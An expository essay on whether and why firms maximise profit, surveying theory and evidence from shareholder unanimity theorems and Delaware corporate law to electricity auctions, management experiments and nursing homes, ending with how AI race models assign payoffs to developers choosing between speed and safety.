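Quite different motives can produce the same market outcome. Yet some economists reverse the selection argument and conclude that if prices and quantities move as the theory predicts, people must be maximising, or at least behaving as if they were.

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker argued that budget constraints alone produce many textbook results about demand, even if consumers choose at random. Suppose people have $100 each and divide it at random between two goods that cost $1 a unit. On average they buy 50 units of each. If the price of one good doubles, they can afford less of it, and their average purchase of it falls to 25. If they also receive an extra $50, enough to afford the old average purchase of both goods, they still buy only 37.5 units of the more expensive one on average. Demand falls as the price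 rises, as textbooks predict, even though these consumers have no preference between the goods.

Accurate prices are likewise weak evidence about the people who set them. Massari found cases with infinitely many traders in which markets select against traders with correct beliefs, yet prices still come to reflect accurate beliefs. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes markets in which traders learn naively from prices, and those prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader.

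In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a laboratory auction with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The rules stopped each buyer program from paying more than its value for the good and each seller program from accepting less than its cost. The programs still captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did.

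Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that random traders reach the competitive price only for some patterns of values and costs. Even so, an observer who measured only the share of possible gains the traders captured could easily mistake Gode and Sunder's programs for skilled profit-seekers.

When Gode and Sunder ran the auction without the ban on loss-making trades, the random programs bought above their values and sold below their costs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders captured less of the possible gains. People who want money avoid loss-making trades even without a ban.

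## The argument that owners agree on profit

Even where competition leaves a firm free to pursue something else, its owners may insist on profit. If owners with different tastes all want as much profit as possible, the assumption that the firm maximizes profit should still hold after a sale, because the new owners will want the same thing. Economists have proved that owners agree under certain conditions, but many real owners don't meet them.

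### Patient and impatient owners

Irving Fisher, in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), explained how owners can agree on an investment even if they disagree about when to spend the proceeds. Suppose a firm must choose between two plans, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10%:

| Plan | Paid this year | Paid next year | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $60 | $44 | $100 |
| Late | $10 | $110 | $110 |

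The present value is what the payments are worth today, so $110 next year counts as $100.

An impatient owner wants to spend everything this year. Under the early plan, this owner can spend the $60 and borrow $40 against next year's payment, which makes $100. Under the late plan, the owner can spend $10 and borrow $100, which makes $110. A patient owner wants to spend everything next year. By lending out this year's payment, this owner can have $110 under the early plan or $121 under the late one. Both owners therefore want the late plan. Economists call this result the *separation theorem*, because the firm can choose its investments without knowing when its owners want to spend.

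Fisher pointed out that the result depends on free and riskless borrowing and lending. If the impatient owner can borrow only at 50%, the early plan provides about $89 this year and the late plan about $83. This owner now wants the early plan, while the patient owner, who lends at 10%, still wants the late one. Puu and Ruiz report in *Investment decisions reconsidered* that Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that choosing the highest present value fails as a rule when borrowing and lending rates differ. Owners of a listed company can often avoid the expensive loan by selling some shares, so the problem is probably worse in family firms.

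### Owners who face risk

For owners to agree when profits are uncertain, they must also be able to trade the firm's risks, the firm must be too small to affect prices, and they must care about the firm only as a source of income.

For example, a farming company might choose between a hardy seed that yields $100 in any weather and a thirsty seed that yields $160 in a wet year and $60 in a dry one. Suppose people can trade two contracts, one that pays $1 if the year is wet and one that pays $1 if it is dry, and each costs 50 cents. At these prices the hardy crop is worth $100 and the thirsty crop $110. Even an owner who dreads dry years should want the thirsty seed, because selling 50 wet-year contracts and buying 50 dry-year ones would guarantee the owner $110 in any weather.

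Without the contracts, owners may disagree. Someone whose other income disappears in a dry year may want the hardy seed, while someone with a secure salary may prefer the thirsty one. The manager can't settle this by calculating which seed is more profitable, because no market price shows what a dollar in a dry year is worth. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of these theorems, Zierhut and Hara (2025) conclude that profit maximisation is not even well defined without such markets. Owners can still agree in special cases, for instance if the firm's technology fixes the ratio between its outputs in different weather, so that they can disagree only about scale.

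A firm that can affect prices creates a different conflict, because its owners may also be its customers. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, imagined a sole carmaker that must paint all its cars either blue or pink. Blue cars would make the company more valuable, but a shareholder who loves pink cars may vote for pink. The same conflict can arise over price. Suppose a monopoly electricity company with a million customers can earn an extra $15 million by raising each customer's bill by $20. Someone who owns a millionth of the company gains $15. If they are also a customer, they lose $5 overall and should vote against the increase.

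Grossman and Stiglitz also showed that owners who plan to sell their shares can disagree with those who plan to keep them, because sellers care about the share price and keepers care about what the firm will eventually pay out. The founders of a young company mostly want to sell and spread their wealth across other investments, so they will agree on maximising its market value. In one of Grossman and Stiglitz's examples, the firm's risks are unrelated to those of other firms, and all the shareholders want it to grow beyond the size that maximises its market value. Growth lowers the price investors will pay for each unit of the firm's risky output, but an owner loses from this only on the shares they sell.

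These conflicts shrink if the firm is small. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, proved that when each firm is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders want it to maximise the market value of its shares, even if some risks have no market. Zierhut and Hara are cautious about this theorem because it assumes that each production plan leads to only one possible set of market prices, an assumption that holds for only a few kinds of preferences. Hart also accepted that shareholders who agree on the goal may disagree about which plan would achieve it, because their beliefs differ.

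### Owners with shares in other firms

Most investors own shares in many companies, and one company's gain may be another's loss. Suppose a project would add $100 to the value of one firm and take $150 from a rival. An investor who owns 1% of only the first firm gains $1, while one who owns 1% of both gains $1 and loses $1.50, for a net loss of $0.50. Although the second investor cares only about money, they want the first firm to drop a profitable project.

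Large fund managers hold big stakes in most listed companies, including direct competitors. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) studied how this affects US air fares. They used a measure of market concentration that treats two airlines with the same owners as partly one firm. By this measure, common ownership increased concentration by ten times the amount that antitrust authorities presume likely to increase market power. When common ownership rose on a route, ticket prices there tended to rise too.

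Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, dispute the interpretation. The measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of the passengers on a route, and they argue that the link with prices comes from the passenger shares. Part of their evidence is a placebo test meant to hold those shares fixed. The original team replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the placebo does not hold them fixed. They argue that it is strongly correlated with the shares because the data do not cover the same observations in every period.

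If the reply is right, it removes one reason to dismiss the original finding, but it doesn't establish that owners caused the higher fares. To raise fares, owners would need some way to influence airline managers. A paper posted by the FTC, a US competition regulator, notes that managers' pay would have to reflect the owners' interest, and that whether it does is an empirical question. The owners would also have to gain overall from higher fares. An investor who holds the whole stock market also owns the companies that buy business travel, and may lose more through those companies than they gain through the airlines.

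Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, does not require directors to take these wider interests into account. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that directors should serve shareholders as owners of many companies, because prudent investors diversify. The court held that a corporation's directors owe duties to its shareholders as investors in that one corporation, a point so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it. The law firm Morris James (2024) explains that the shareholder's theory would have required directors to do what is best for the economy as a whole. The ruling therefore supports modeling a firm as pursuing its own profit, even where most of its owners would be richer if it did something else.

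### Owners with moral concerns

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Owners who care about other things can spend their dividends on them. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that executives should serve the owners but deny that this usually means maximising profit.

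Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charity. If a company gives away $50, its shareholders could have given the same $50 themselves. But some harms are inseparable from the way a company earns its money. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve less by spending the profits on gun control than by stopping the sales.

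In their model, an owner puts some weight on harm to others, but only when they feel responsible for the decision. Suppose a company can earn $150 million and cause $60 million of pollution, or earn $100 million and cause none. The clean option costs the owners $50 million and prevents $60 million of harm. An owner will vote for it if they would give up more than about 83 cents (50/60 of a dollar) to prevent a dollar of harm to others.

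The same owners might still sell the company to someone who will pollute. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers shareholders a price that values the clean company at $130 million. The bidder warns that if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused will have to sell later at a price based on $110 million. Each small shareholder should accept. If the bid fails, they can buy their shares back at the old price, based on $100 million. If it succeeds, they avoid the lower price. One small holding almost never decides the outcome, so they hardly feel responsible for it. The bidder gets a company worth $150 million for $130 million, even if most shareholders would have voted against the pollution.

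A bidder with moral concerns has no such opportunity, because buying the polluting company costs $150 million and cleaning it up leaves a company worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency *amoral drift*. They think it may have weakened, because Delaware courts have made it hard to threaten holdouts with a much lower price, and companies can adopt defences that in effect force a bidder to win a vote.

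The argument that competition drives out good behaviour also needs qualifying, because competition can reduce the profit owners give up by behaving well. Suppose a company can make 10 units at a cost of $5 each with a dirty technology or $8 each with a clean one. At a price of $10, the dirty technology earns $50 and the clean one $20, so being clean costs the owners $30. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the dirty technology earns $20, while a clean company would close and earn nothing. Refusing to pollute now costs only $20, so owners are more likely to vote for it. However, Hart and Zingales warn that shareholders may care about keeping the company alive, and may care less about ethics as they get poorer.

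One objection to Hart and Zingales's proposal is that governments should deal with pollution and other harms. They reply that politics often works badly, and that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into regulations. Another objection is that managers could excuse self-serving decisions as ethical ones. Hart and Zingales consider this a legitimate worry and suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy. They leave open what owners should do if a dirtier rival would take over any business the owners refuse.

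The model's predictions also depend heavily on how responsible each owner feels. Hart and Zingales assume that someone with a millionth of the shares feels responsible for a millionth of the harm, or $60 in the pollution example. If this owner felt responsible for all $60 million, they would give up $50 to prevent it even if they valued a dollar of harm to others at only a thousandth of a cent. Almost everyone would then vote for the clean option. Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm. This also matters, because a rich buyer who felt such satisfaction might be willing to lose $50 million cleaning up a company. They support this assumption with a study in which 10–25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call.

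In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales cite the growing number of shareholders who press companies for environmental and social changes, some of which may lower the share price. If these shareholders sincerely want the changes, a model in which owners want only market value is wrong about their objective.

### Managers with aims of their own

Even if all the owners want profit, the managers who make the decisions may not. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict in 1976. Suppose a luxurious office would cost the firm $100,000, and a manager would enjoy it as much as an extra $60,000. A manager who owns the whole firm would bear the full cost and so decides against the office, but one who owns 20% would bear only $20,000 of it and so buys the office.

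If the founder sells 80% of the firm, investors who foresee this will pay $80,000 less for their shares. The founder then bears the whole $100,000 in exchange for an office worth $60,000, and would be better off making a believable promise not to buy it. Founders therefore have a reason to accept audits and limits on their own powers. Jensen and Meckling counted both the cost of these controls and the waste that remains as the cost of separating ownership from management.

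William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers of large firms want sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm can sell *q* units at a price of 20 − *q*, and each unit costs 8 to make, so its profit is *q* × (12 − *q*). A profit maximiser makes 6 units and earns a profit of 36. A manager who wants the most revenue but needs a profit of at least 32 makes 8.

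The two firms also respond differently to a fixed tax. If the tax is 3, the profit maximiser still makes 6 units, because the tax is the same whatever it does. The other manager now has to earn 35 before tax and cuts output to 7. An economist who had assumed profit maximisation would have predicted no change.

Pay linked to profit can narrow the gap, but it works better for some decisions than for others. To stop a manager with no shares from buying the office, owners would have to tie 60 cents of pay to every dollar of profit, which no large company could afford. But if a manager would enjoy running a newly acquired company as much as an extra $1 million, and the purchase would cost shareholders $100 million, a bonus of just over 1% of profit is enough to prevent it. Pay can therefore make profit dominant in a firm's biggest decisions while managers still indulge themselves in small ones.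 (In an industry with few firms, owners may even choose to reward sales, because this can make rivals cut back.)

Takeovers can also discipline managers. Defenders of the profit assumption argue, as Grossman and Stiglitz report, that if a firm strayed far from maximum value, someone would buy it, change its policy and make a capital gain. But the bidder must expect to gain more than the takeover costs. Before the tax, Baumol's manager gives up 4 of a possible 36 in profit, so a bidder who would have to spend the equivalent of 5 leaves the firm alone. A bid can also fail because small shareholders who expect it to succeed and raise profits will want to keep their shares, unless the bidder can force them out cheaply. Rules that protect shareholders from being forced out this way therefore make it harder to take over a firm from wasteful managers.

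### How far the law requires profit

The law determines what owners can demand, so it is part of the regime in which a firm operates. The best-known test is Chandler's ruling in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), from Delaware's Court of Chancery. The classified advertising website craigslist charged only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares and ran it largely as a community service. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for a 28.4% stake, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each.

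When eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a *rights plan*, which deters an unwelcome shareholder from building up a large stake by threatening to dilute it. The plan also made it hard for eBay to sell its shares as a single block. The two men said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture after their deaths. Chandler cancelled the plan. He found that they had acted to punish eBay and had not shown that the culture made money for shareholders. He also ruled that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not use such a plan to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximising shareholders' wealth, because they have a duty to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

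Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, notes that many commentators took the ruling to mean that maximising shareholders' wealth is the only legal aim of a for-profit company. But the ruling left craigslist's two majority owners a great deal of freedom. Chandler didn't order the company to charge for more advertisements, and the owners remained in control. He also repeated that in ordinary business decisions, courts will not question a rational judgement that higher wages or charitable gifts ultimately benefit shareholders. Hart and Zingales conclude that boards are safe from most lawsuits unless they enrich themselves or say openly that they are not maximising value. They therefore reject the claim by Martin Shkreli, a drug company executive, that Delaware law required his fifty-fold increase in the price of a medicine.

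Since 2013 Delaware has offered companies another form, the *public benefit corporation*, which the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both use. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of an ordinary company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially.

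The difference is clearest when a company is sold. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for shareholders. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery ruled that this duty does not apply to public benefit corporations. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as the first on the duties of these companies' directors.

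The case concerned MPower, a student lender that urgently needed cash. Its directors accepted a rescue that would let two investors raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, alleging that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better offer. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the court dismissed the suit partly because the complaint addressed only the shareholders' financial interests. To show that the directors were uninformed, the shareholders would have had to address all three interests.

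This makes it harder for owners to insist on profit, but it gives the intended beneficiaries no power to insist on the public benefit. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of that benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company worth $50 billion, that is a stake of $1 billion. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

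Shareholders who qualify to sue will rarely win. Under the law, directors have done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." In the MPower case, the court took the last condition to mean that the company must not have given something away for essentially nothing. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the directors set the goals and choose how to measure them. Only shareholders have a right to the report, unless the company's own rules require publication.

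Hart and Zingales doubted in 2017 that founders could write mission statements clear enough to enforce, since courts already hesitate to second-guess boards whose only goal is market value. The statute permits directors to give up profit for the mission, but they can usually put profit first if they prefer. Their choice depends largely on who they are, and therefore on the shareholders who elect them. Since 2020, a firm has no longer needed a supermajority vote to leave the form, so a new majority owner who wants only money can replace the board or turn the firm back into an ordinary company.

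## How firms measure up as profit maximisers

Neither competition nor ownership guarantees that a firm maximises profit, so economists have also examined what firms do. Some check whether a firm's choices are consistent with one another. Others estimate how much more a firm could have earned and try to find out why it didn't.

### A test based on prices and quantities

Economists can test whether a firm maximises profit without knowing its technology or its managers' intentions. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, compared the plans a firm chose at different dates, where a plan lists what the firm buys and what it makes. If the technology has not changed, the firm could have used any of these plans at any of the dates. A profit maximiser's plan for each date must therefore earn at least as much, at that date's prices, as any plan it chose at another date.

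For example, a firm might make these choices:

| Date | Output price | Input price | Units made | Inputs used | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

At the first date's prices, the second plan would have earned 8 × 10 − 12 × 4 = 32 instead of 20, so the firm fails. If the first plan had yielded 12 units, it would have earned 40 at the first date's prices and nothing at the second date's, and the firm would pass.

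The firm in the table does pass a weaker test, for minimising cost. Its other plan would not have produced as much output for less money at either date. So the firm may be keeping its costs down but producing too much at the first date to maximise profit, as a manager who wants sales would.

Hardly any firm maximises profit exactly. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, proposed measuring how far a firm falls short by the extra profit it could have made. In this example, the firm could have made 12 more, or 60% of its actual profit. Varian suggested 5% as a reasonable limit for calling a firm "more-or-less" a maximiser, although the right limit depends on the problem. The percentage can mislead when profits are thin, since the same 12 is only 12% of the firm's revenue.

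### What the test cannot separate

A failure may have nothing to do with the firm's objective. The firm may have learned to make 8 units from 12 inputs only after the first date. Varian noted that if most failures involve plans that a firm adopted later, technical progress is a likely cause. If the data cover several firms and most failures involve one of them, that firm may lack the others' technology.

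The manager may also have chosen the first plan before knowing the prices. With an output price of 10, that plan is more profitable if inputs cost less than 2.5. A manager who expected them to cost 2 would have chosen it to maximise profit, and would have been wrong only about the input price.

Market power can also make a profit maximiser fail the test, which assumes that a firm can sell as much as it likes at the going price. Suppose a monopolist has costs of 8 per unit and can sell *q* units at a price of 20 − *q*. It makes 6 units, sells them at 14 and earns 36. Later, demand rises and it makes 8 units. Eight units sold at the earlier price of 14 would have earned 48, so the monopolist fails the test. But making 8 units earlier would have lowered the price to 12 and the profit to 32.

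Passing the test is also weak evidence that a firm maximises profit. Varian proved that if a firm passes, some well-behaved technology would make its choices the most profitable ones, but the firm's real technology may be different. A company that gives up $2 million every year to keep its factory in the founder's home town can pass indefinitely, because the test only compares the company's choices with each other and it has never chosen the cheaper location.

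### Profit that firms fail to collect

If economists know a firm's costs, they can compare its profit with the most it could have earned. This is possible in the Texas electricity market, where data on each plant's fuel efficiency are public. Power companies there sell most of their output by private contract, but an auction for 2–5% of it deals with last-minute changes such as an unexpectedly hot afternoon. Each company submits a schedule of the prices at which it would raise or lower its output.

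Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied weekday evening electricity auctions from September 2001 to January 2003. They calculated how much more each of 35 companies could have earned with ideal bids than by not bidding, and what share of that gain it captured. Reliant, the second-largest company, captured 79%. TXU, the largest, captured 39%, and 22 of the companies captured less than 20%. Most of them asked too much for extra power and so sold too little. On one evening, for example, Guadalupe Power Partners could have produced extra power for $28 per megawatt-hour but offered none below $33.

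An economist who didn't know Guadalupe's costs and assumed that it maximised profit would probably have concluded that its plant was expensive to run. Economists often infer costs from prices in this way, but Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) warn in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* that if firms may not be maximising profit, several combinations of cost and behaviour can explain the same prices.

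The companies' low profits were not due to a lack of information. They would have earned $1,193 an hour on average by simply assuming that rivals would bid as they had three days earlier, against $1,204 with ideal bids. A lack of profit-seeking shareholders doesn't explain the low profits either, since city-owned utilities did about as well as investor-owned ones of similar size.

Hortaçsu and Puller favour the explanation that good bidding costs too much for a small company. One market participant told them that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. This explanation is convincing for the city utility of Denton, which could have earned only $20 more in the hour they studied, but less so for Guadalupe, which missed about $2,240. Over 250 weekdays, Guadalupe would miss $560,000 from that hour alone, although evenings are probably more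 profitable than other hours.

The percentages also cover only a small part of each company's business. If the companies made as much as possible from their private contracts, they earned about 80% of their maximum overall profit on average. But the missed sales raised production costs across the market, because cheap plants stood idle while more expensive ones ran. On the evenings with enough data, production in the auction cost 27% more than necessary, and most of the excess came from companies that bid poorly rather than from large ones using their market power.

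Grocery chains miss out on profit in a different way. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used checkout records to compare prices across the branches of 73 chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in every branch, even though the branches served customers with very different incomes and faced different competitors. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how strongly each branch's customers respond to prices, and calculated that the median chain gives up about $16 million a year by not tailoring its prices to those responses.

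Suppose a chain has two stores and, for simplicity, its goods cost nothing. One store sells 12 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and the other sells 10 − *p*. The best local prices are 6 and 5, which earn 36 + 25 = 61. The best single price is 5.50, which earns 60.50. If the chain charges that single price, it is 8% too low at the first store and 10% too high at the second, but the chain loses less than 1% of its profit. An economist who assumed profit maximisation would therefore predict the chain's profit much more accurately than its prices.

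The error in prices matters when conditions change. If a factory closes in the second town and demand there falls to 8 − *p*, a chain with local prices would cut its price in that town from 5 to 4 and leave the other price unchanged. A chain with a single price would cut it from 5.50 to 5 in both towns. The town that lost its factory would get half the cut it would get under local pricing, and the other town would get a cut even though its demand had not changed.

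People in the industry often told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that uniform pricing came from inertia among managers or from fear that customers would resent different prices. That fear is consistent with profit-seeking, because angry customers may shop elsewhere. A single national price may also raise profits if it commits the chain not to start local price wars. The $16 million loss is measured against a model that leaves out these effects, so part of it may be profit the chains could never have earned.

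An experiment is better evidence that firms overlook profit, because it can show what they do once someone points out what they are missing. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with other plants. The consultants helped with routine matters such as quality control and inventory. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants.

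Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, puts the gain in profit at about $325,000 a year. The consultants estimated that the same help would have cost a paying firm around $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in roughly nine months. The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems, and firms that got no further help typically did not adopt the more complex practices.

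Bloom and colleagues concluded that firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Does Management Matter?*, the firms often had not heard of the practices or did not see how they could help. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms, partly because managers at better-run firms lacked the time to expand and take customers from them.

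*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms in the study. The most common reasons for dropping a practice included managers leaving and directors lacking time.

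The claim that the firms maximise profits becomes hard to refute, like Stigler and Becker's explanations from hidden skills, if one says that the firms had been maximising all along with an inferior technology and that the consultants gave them a better one. It would also be of little use for prediction, since an economist could not have inferred from the firms' prices or machinery that they were about to become 17% more productive.

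### Owners who accept less money

The Indian owners apparently wanted the money once they knew how to get it, but some owners knowingly give up profit and are content to do so. Scott Morton and Podolny (2002), in *Love or Money?*, surveyed winery owners in California and compared their motives with the quality and price of their wine.

Of 181 winery owners in Scott Morton and Podolny's survey, 59% gave love of wine as a motive and 56% gave the lifestyle. On average, owners had two motives other than money. When asked whether they aimed to cover their costs or make a profit, 98% chose profit, but about 55% of those who answered a further question had no target rate of return. These figures suggest that an owner can want profit without trying to maximise it.

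Owners with strong non-financial motives were more likely than profit-oriented owners to make high-quality wine, and they charged more for wine of a given quality. Scott Morton and Podolny argue that these owners help profit-seeking competitors by competing less hard on price. But their taste for quality can also crowd profit-seekers out of the top of the market. Competition then fails to remove the owners with other aims, and may even leave part of the market to them.

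The owners reported their own motives, and people who make expensive wine may like to say they do it for love. Owners also chose which wineries to buy or start. The survey therefore can't show that the same winery would make cheaper wine if a profit-seeker bought it.

Studying firms before and after a sale comes closer to answering that question. Private equity firms raise money from investors, buy companies, and usually plan to sell them within several years. Their share of skilled nursing homes in the US rose from less than 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

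Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used Medicare records to study how private equity ownership of nursing homes affected patients. Homes owned by private equity admit healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. The researchers instead used how close patients live to such a home, which influences the home they choose but should have little to do with how ill they are. They estimated that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%, so if 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, 111 would die. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. The mortality estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depends on distance, and other patients may have fared differently.

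About 70% of US nursing homes already operate for profit, as Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* reports, so this is probably not just the effect of bringing the profit motive into health care. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that having so many for-profit homes allowed the researchers to compare private equity with ordinary for-profit owners. Because private equity firms bought both independent homes and chains, the researchers could also separate the effect of the new owner from that of joining a chain.

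A model that gives all for-profit owners the same objective would predict no difference between them. The previous owners may have given up some profit to look after patients better, or they may have wanted just as much money but not known how far they could cut staff. Or the new owners may have cared less about what happened after they sold the home, so damage to its reputation mattered less to them. Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, told Quartz that nursing homes have little incentive to provide better care or even to keep patients alive, especially when they focus on short-term results. His point is about what is profitable under existing rules, so it would apply to any owner who wanted only money. The study is strong evidence that a sale can change how a for-profit business behaves, but we can infer little from it about which motive changed.

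### Executives who protect quarterly earnings

Large listed companies have analysts and advisers, so they are less likely than a small textile firm to overlook profit, but their executives may still knowingly give it up. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives about how they manage reported earnings. About 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth. Most would also avoid starting a value-adding project if it meant missing analysts' forecast for the current quarter.

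The executives preferred to change what the company did, even at some long-term cost, rather than use the discretion accounting rules gave them. A company about to miss its earnings target might therefore postpone maintenance when a permitted accounting change would have had the same effect on reported earnings. Postponing maintenance costs the company money, while the accounting change mostly moves profit from one year to another.

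Shareholders might sometimes want a company to delay a valuable project to avoid missing its earnings forecast. Graham and colleagues found that executives worry about a severe market reaction to a missed target. If a miss would depress the share price for a while, owners who are about to sell will want the company to wait. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price will want the same, so an observer cannot tell from the delay alone whose interests the executive is serving.

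A count of executives who would sacrifice some value doesn't measure how much they sacrifice. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, argued that the total is large, exceeding the losses in then-recent high-profile fraud cases. What executives say they would do is weaker evidence than the bids in Texas or the experiment in India, though they have little reason to invent a habit that makes them look bad.

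### Which changes close the gap

Firms give up profit because they make mistakes, because managers serve their own interests, or because owners have aims other than profit. A firm could lose the same $16 million a year for any of these reasons, and a change of regime would affect the loss differently in each case.

Suppose a grocery chain charges the same prices in every store. If its managers don't know how much demand differs between stores, inexpensive software that estimates this should lead them to set local prices. If they know but dislike the extra work and complaints that local pricing would bring, the software won't change prices, but a large enough bonus for higher profit might. If the family that owns the chain thinks it unfair to charge one town more than another, neither the software nor the bonus will matter much, because the family can overrule its managers. Prices might then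 change only when the family sells the chain.

A change in a firm's behaviour after a sale doesn't prove that the old owner had other aims, because the new owner may also correct mistakes. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated a large Texas power company that bids skilfully taking over the bidding of a small one that doesn't. The small company's low-cost plants ran more often, and the market produced power at lower cost despite having fewer competitors. The simulation doesn't require the two companies to have different aims. When the large company took over a medium-sized one instead, its greater market power outweighed the better bidding, and costs rose.

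Giving firms information while everything else stays the same can help to separate error from the other causes. Many of the Indian firms adopted the practices under the same owners and with the same competitors, which suggests that they had wanted the profit all along. An economist who had watched them pass it up for years might have wrongly concluded that they cared about something else. But the firms later dropped half the practices, which shows that a mistake can return when the people who knew better leave.

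Larger stakes should also reduce errors, because they make it worth paying for analysis. Among Texas companies that did their own bidding, those with more to sell captured a larger share of the available profit. However, improvement was slow, at about three percentage points every hundred days. A model that assumes profit maximisation may therefore fit a new market poorly for years, even if every firm in it wants only profit.

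Tougher competition puts the most pressure on people who depend on the firm for money. A salaried manager who wastes profit may have to stop when the firm can no longer cover its costs. A badly run firm may have to find out what it is doing wrong or close. But a winery owner who made a fortune elsewhere can keep paying for the pleasure of making good wine as long as the fortune lasts.

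## What models of AI races assume developers want

Researchers who want to predict how AI developers will trade speed against caution usually build a *race model*, a game in which developers gain by being ahead but raise the risk of harm by moving faster. To solve the game, they must assign each developer a *payoff* for every possible outcome, a number that represents how much the developer wants that outcome. Some payoffs count only profit, and others count winning for its own sake. Most leave out a disaster's harm to people outside the industry.

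### Teams that want to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore win through higher capability or by choosing a lower safety level, and capability matters more when *µ* is large.

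In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is called *enmity*. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The payoff doesn't include money, although lost profit could be one source of enmity.

Suppose a company would earn $100 billion if it won, $20 billion if a rival's AI worked, and nothing after a disaster. A rival's success is worth a fifth as much as its own, so the company's enmity is 0.8. Two such companies compete with *µ* at 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.8 times the safety level, because the winner's AI has to work for anyone to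 benefit. But lowering safety also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the company would have won anyway.

In *equilibrium*, where neither company can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the cost. Then 0.8 × safety = 0.5, so each company chooses a safety level of 0.625 and the chance of disaster is 37.5%.

Now suppose each company also counts a disaster as a loss of $300 billion. Its own success is then $400 billion better than a disaster, and its rival's success is $320 billion better. Enmity falls to 0.2, and both companies choose complete safety. They would earn the same amounts as before, so the change comes entirely from what the modeller counts in the payoff.

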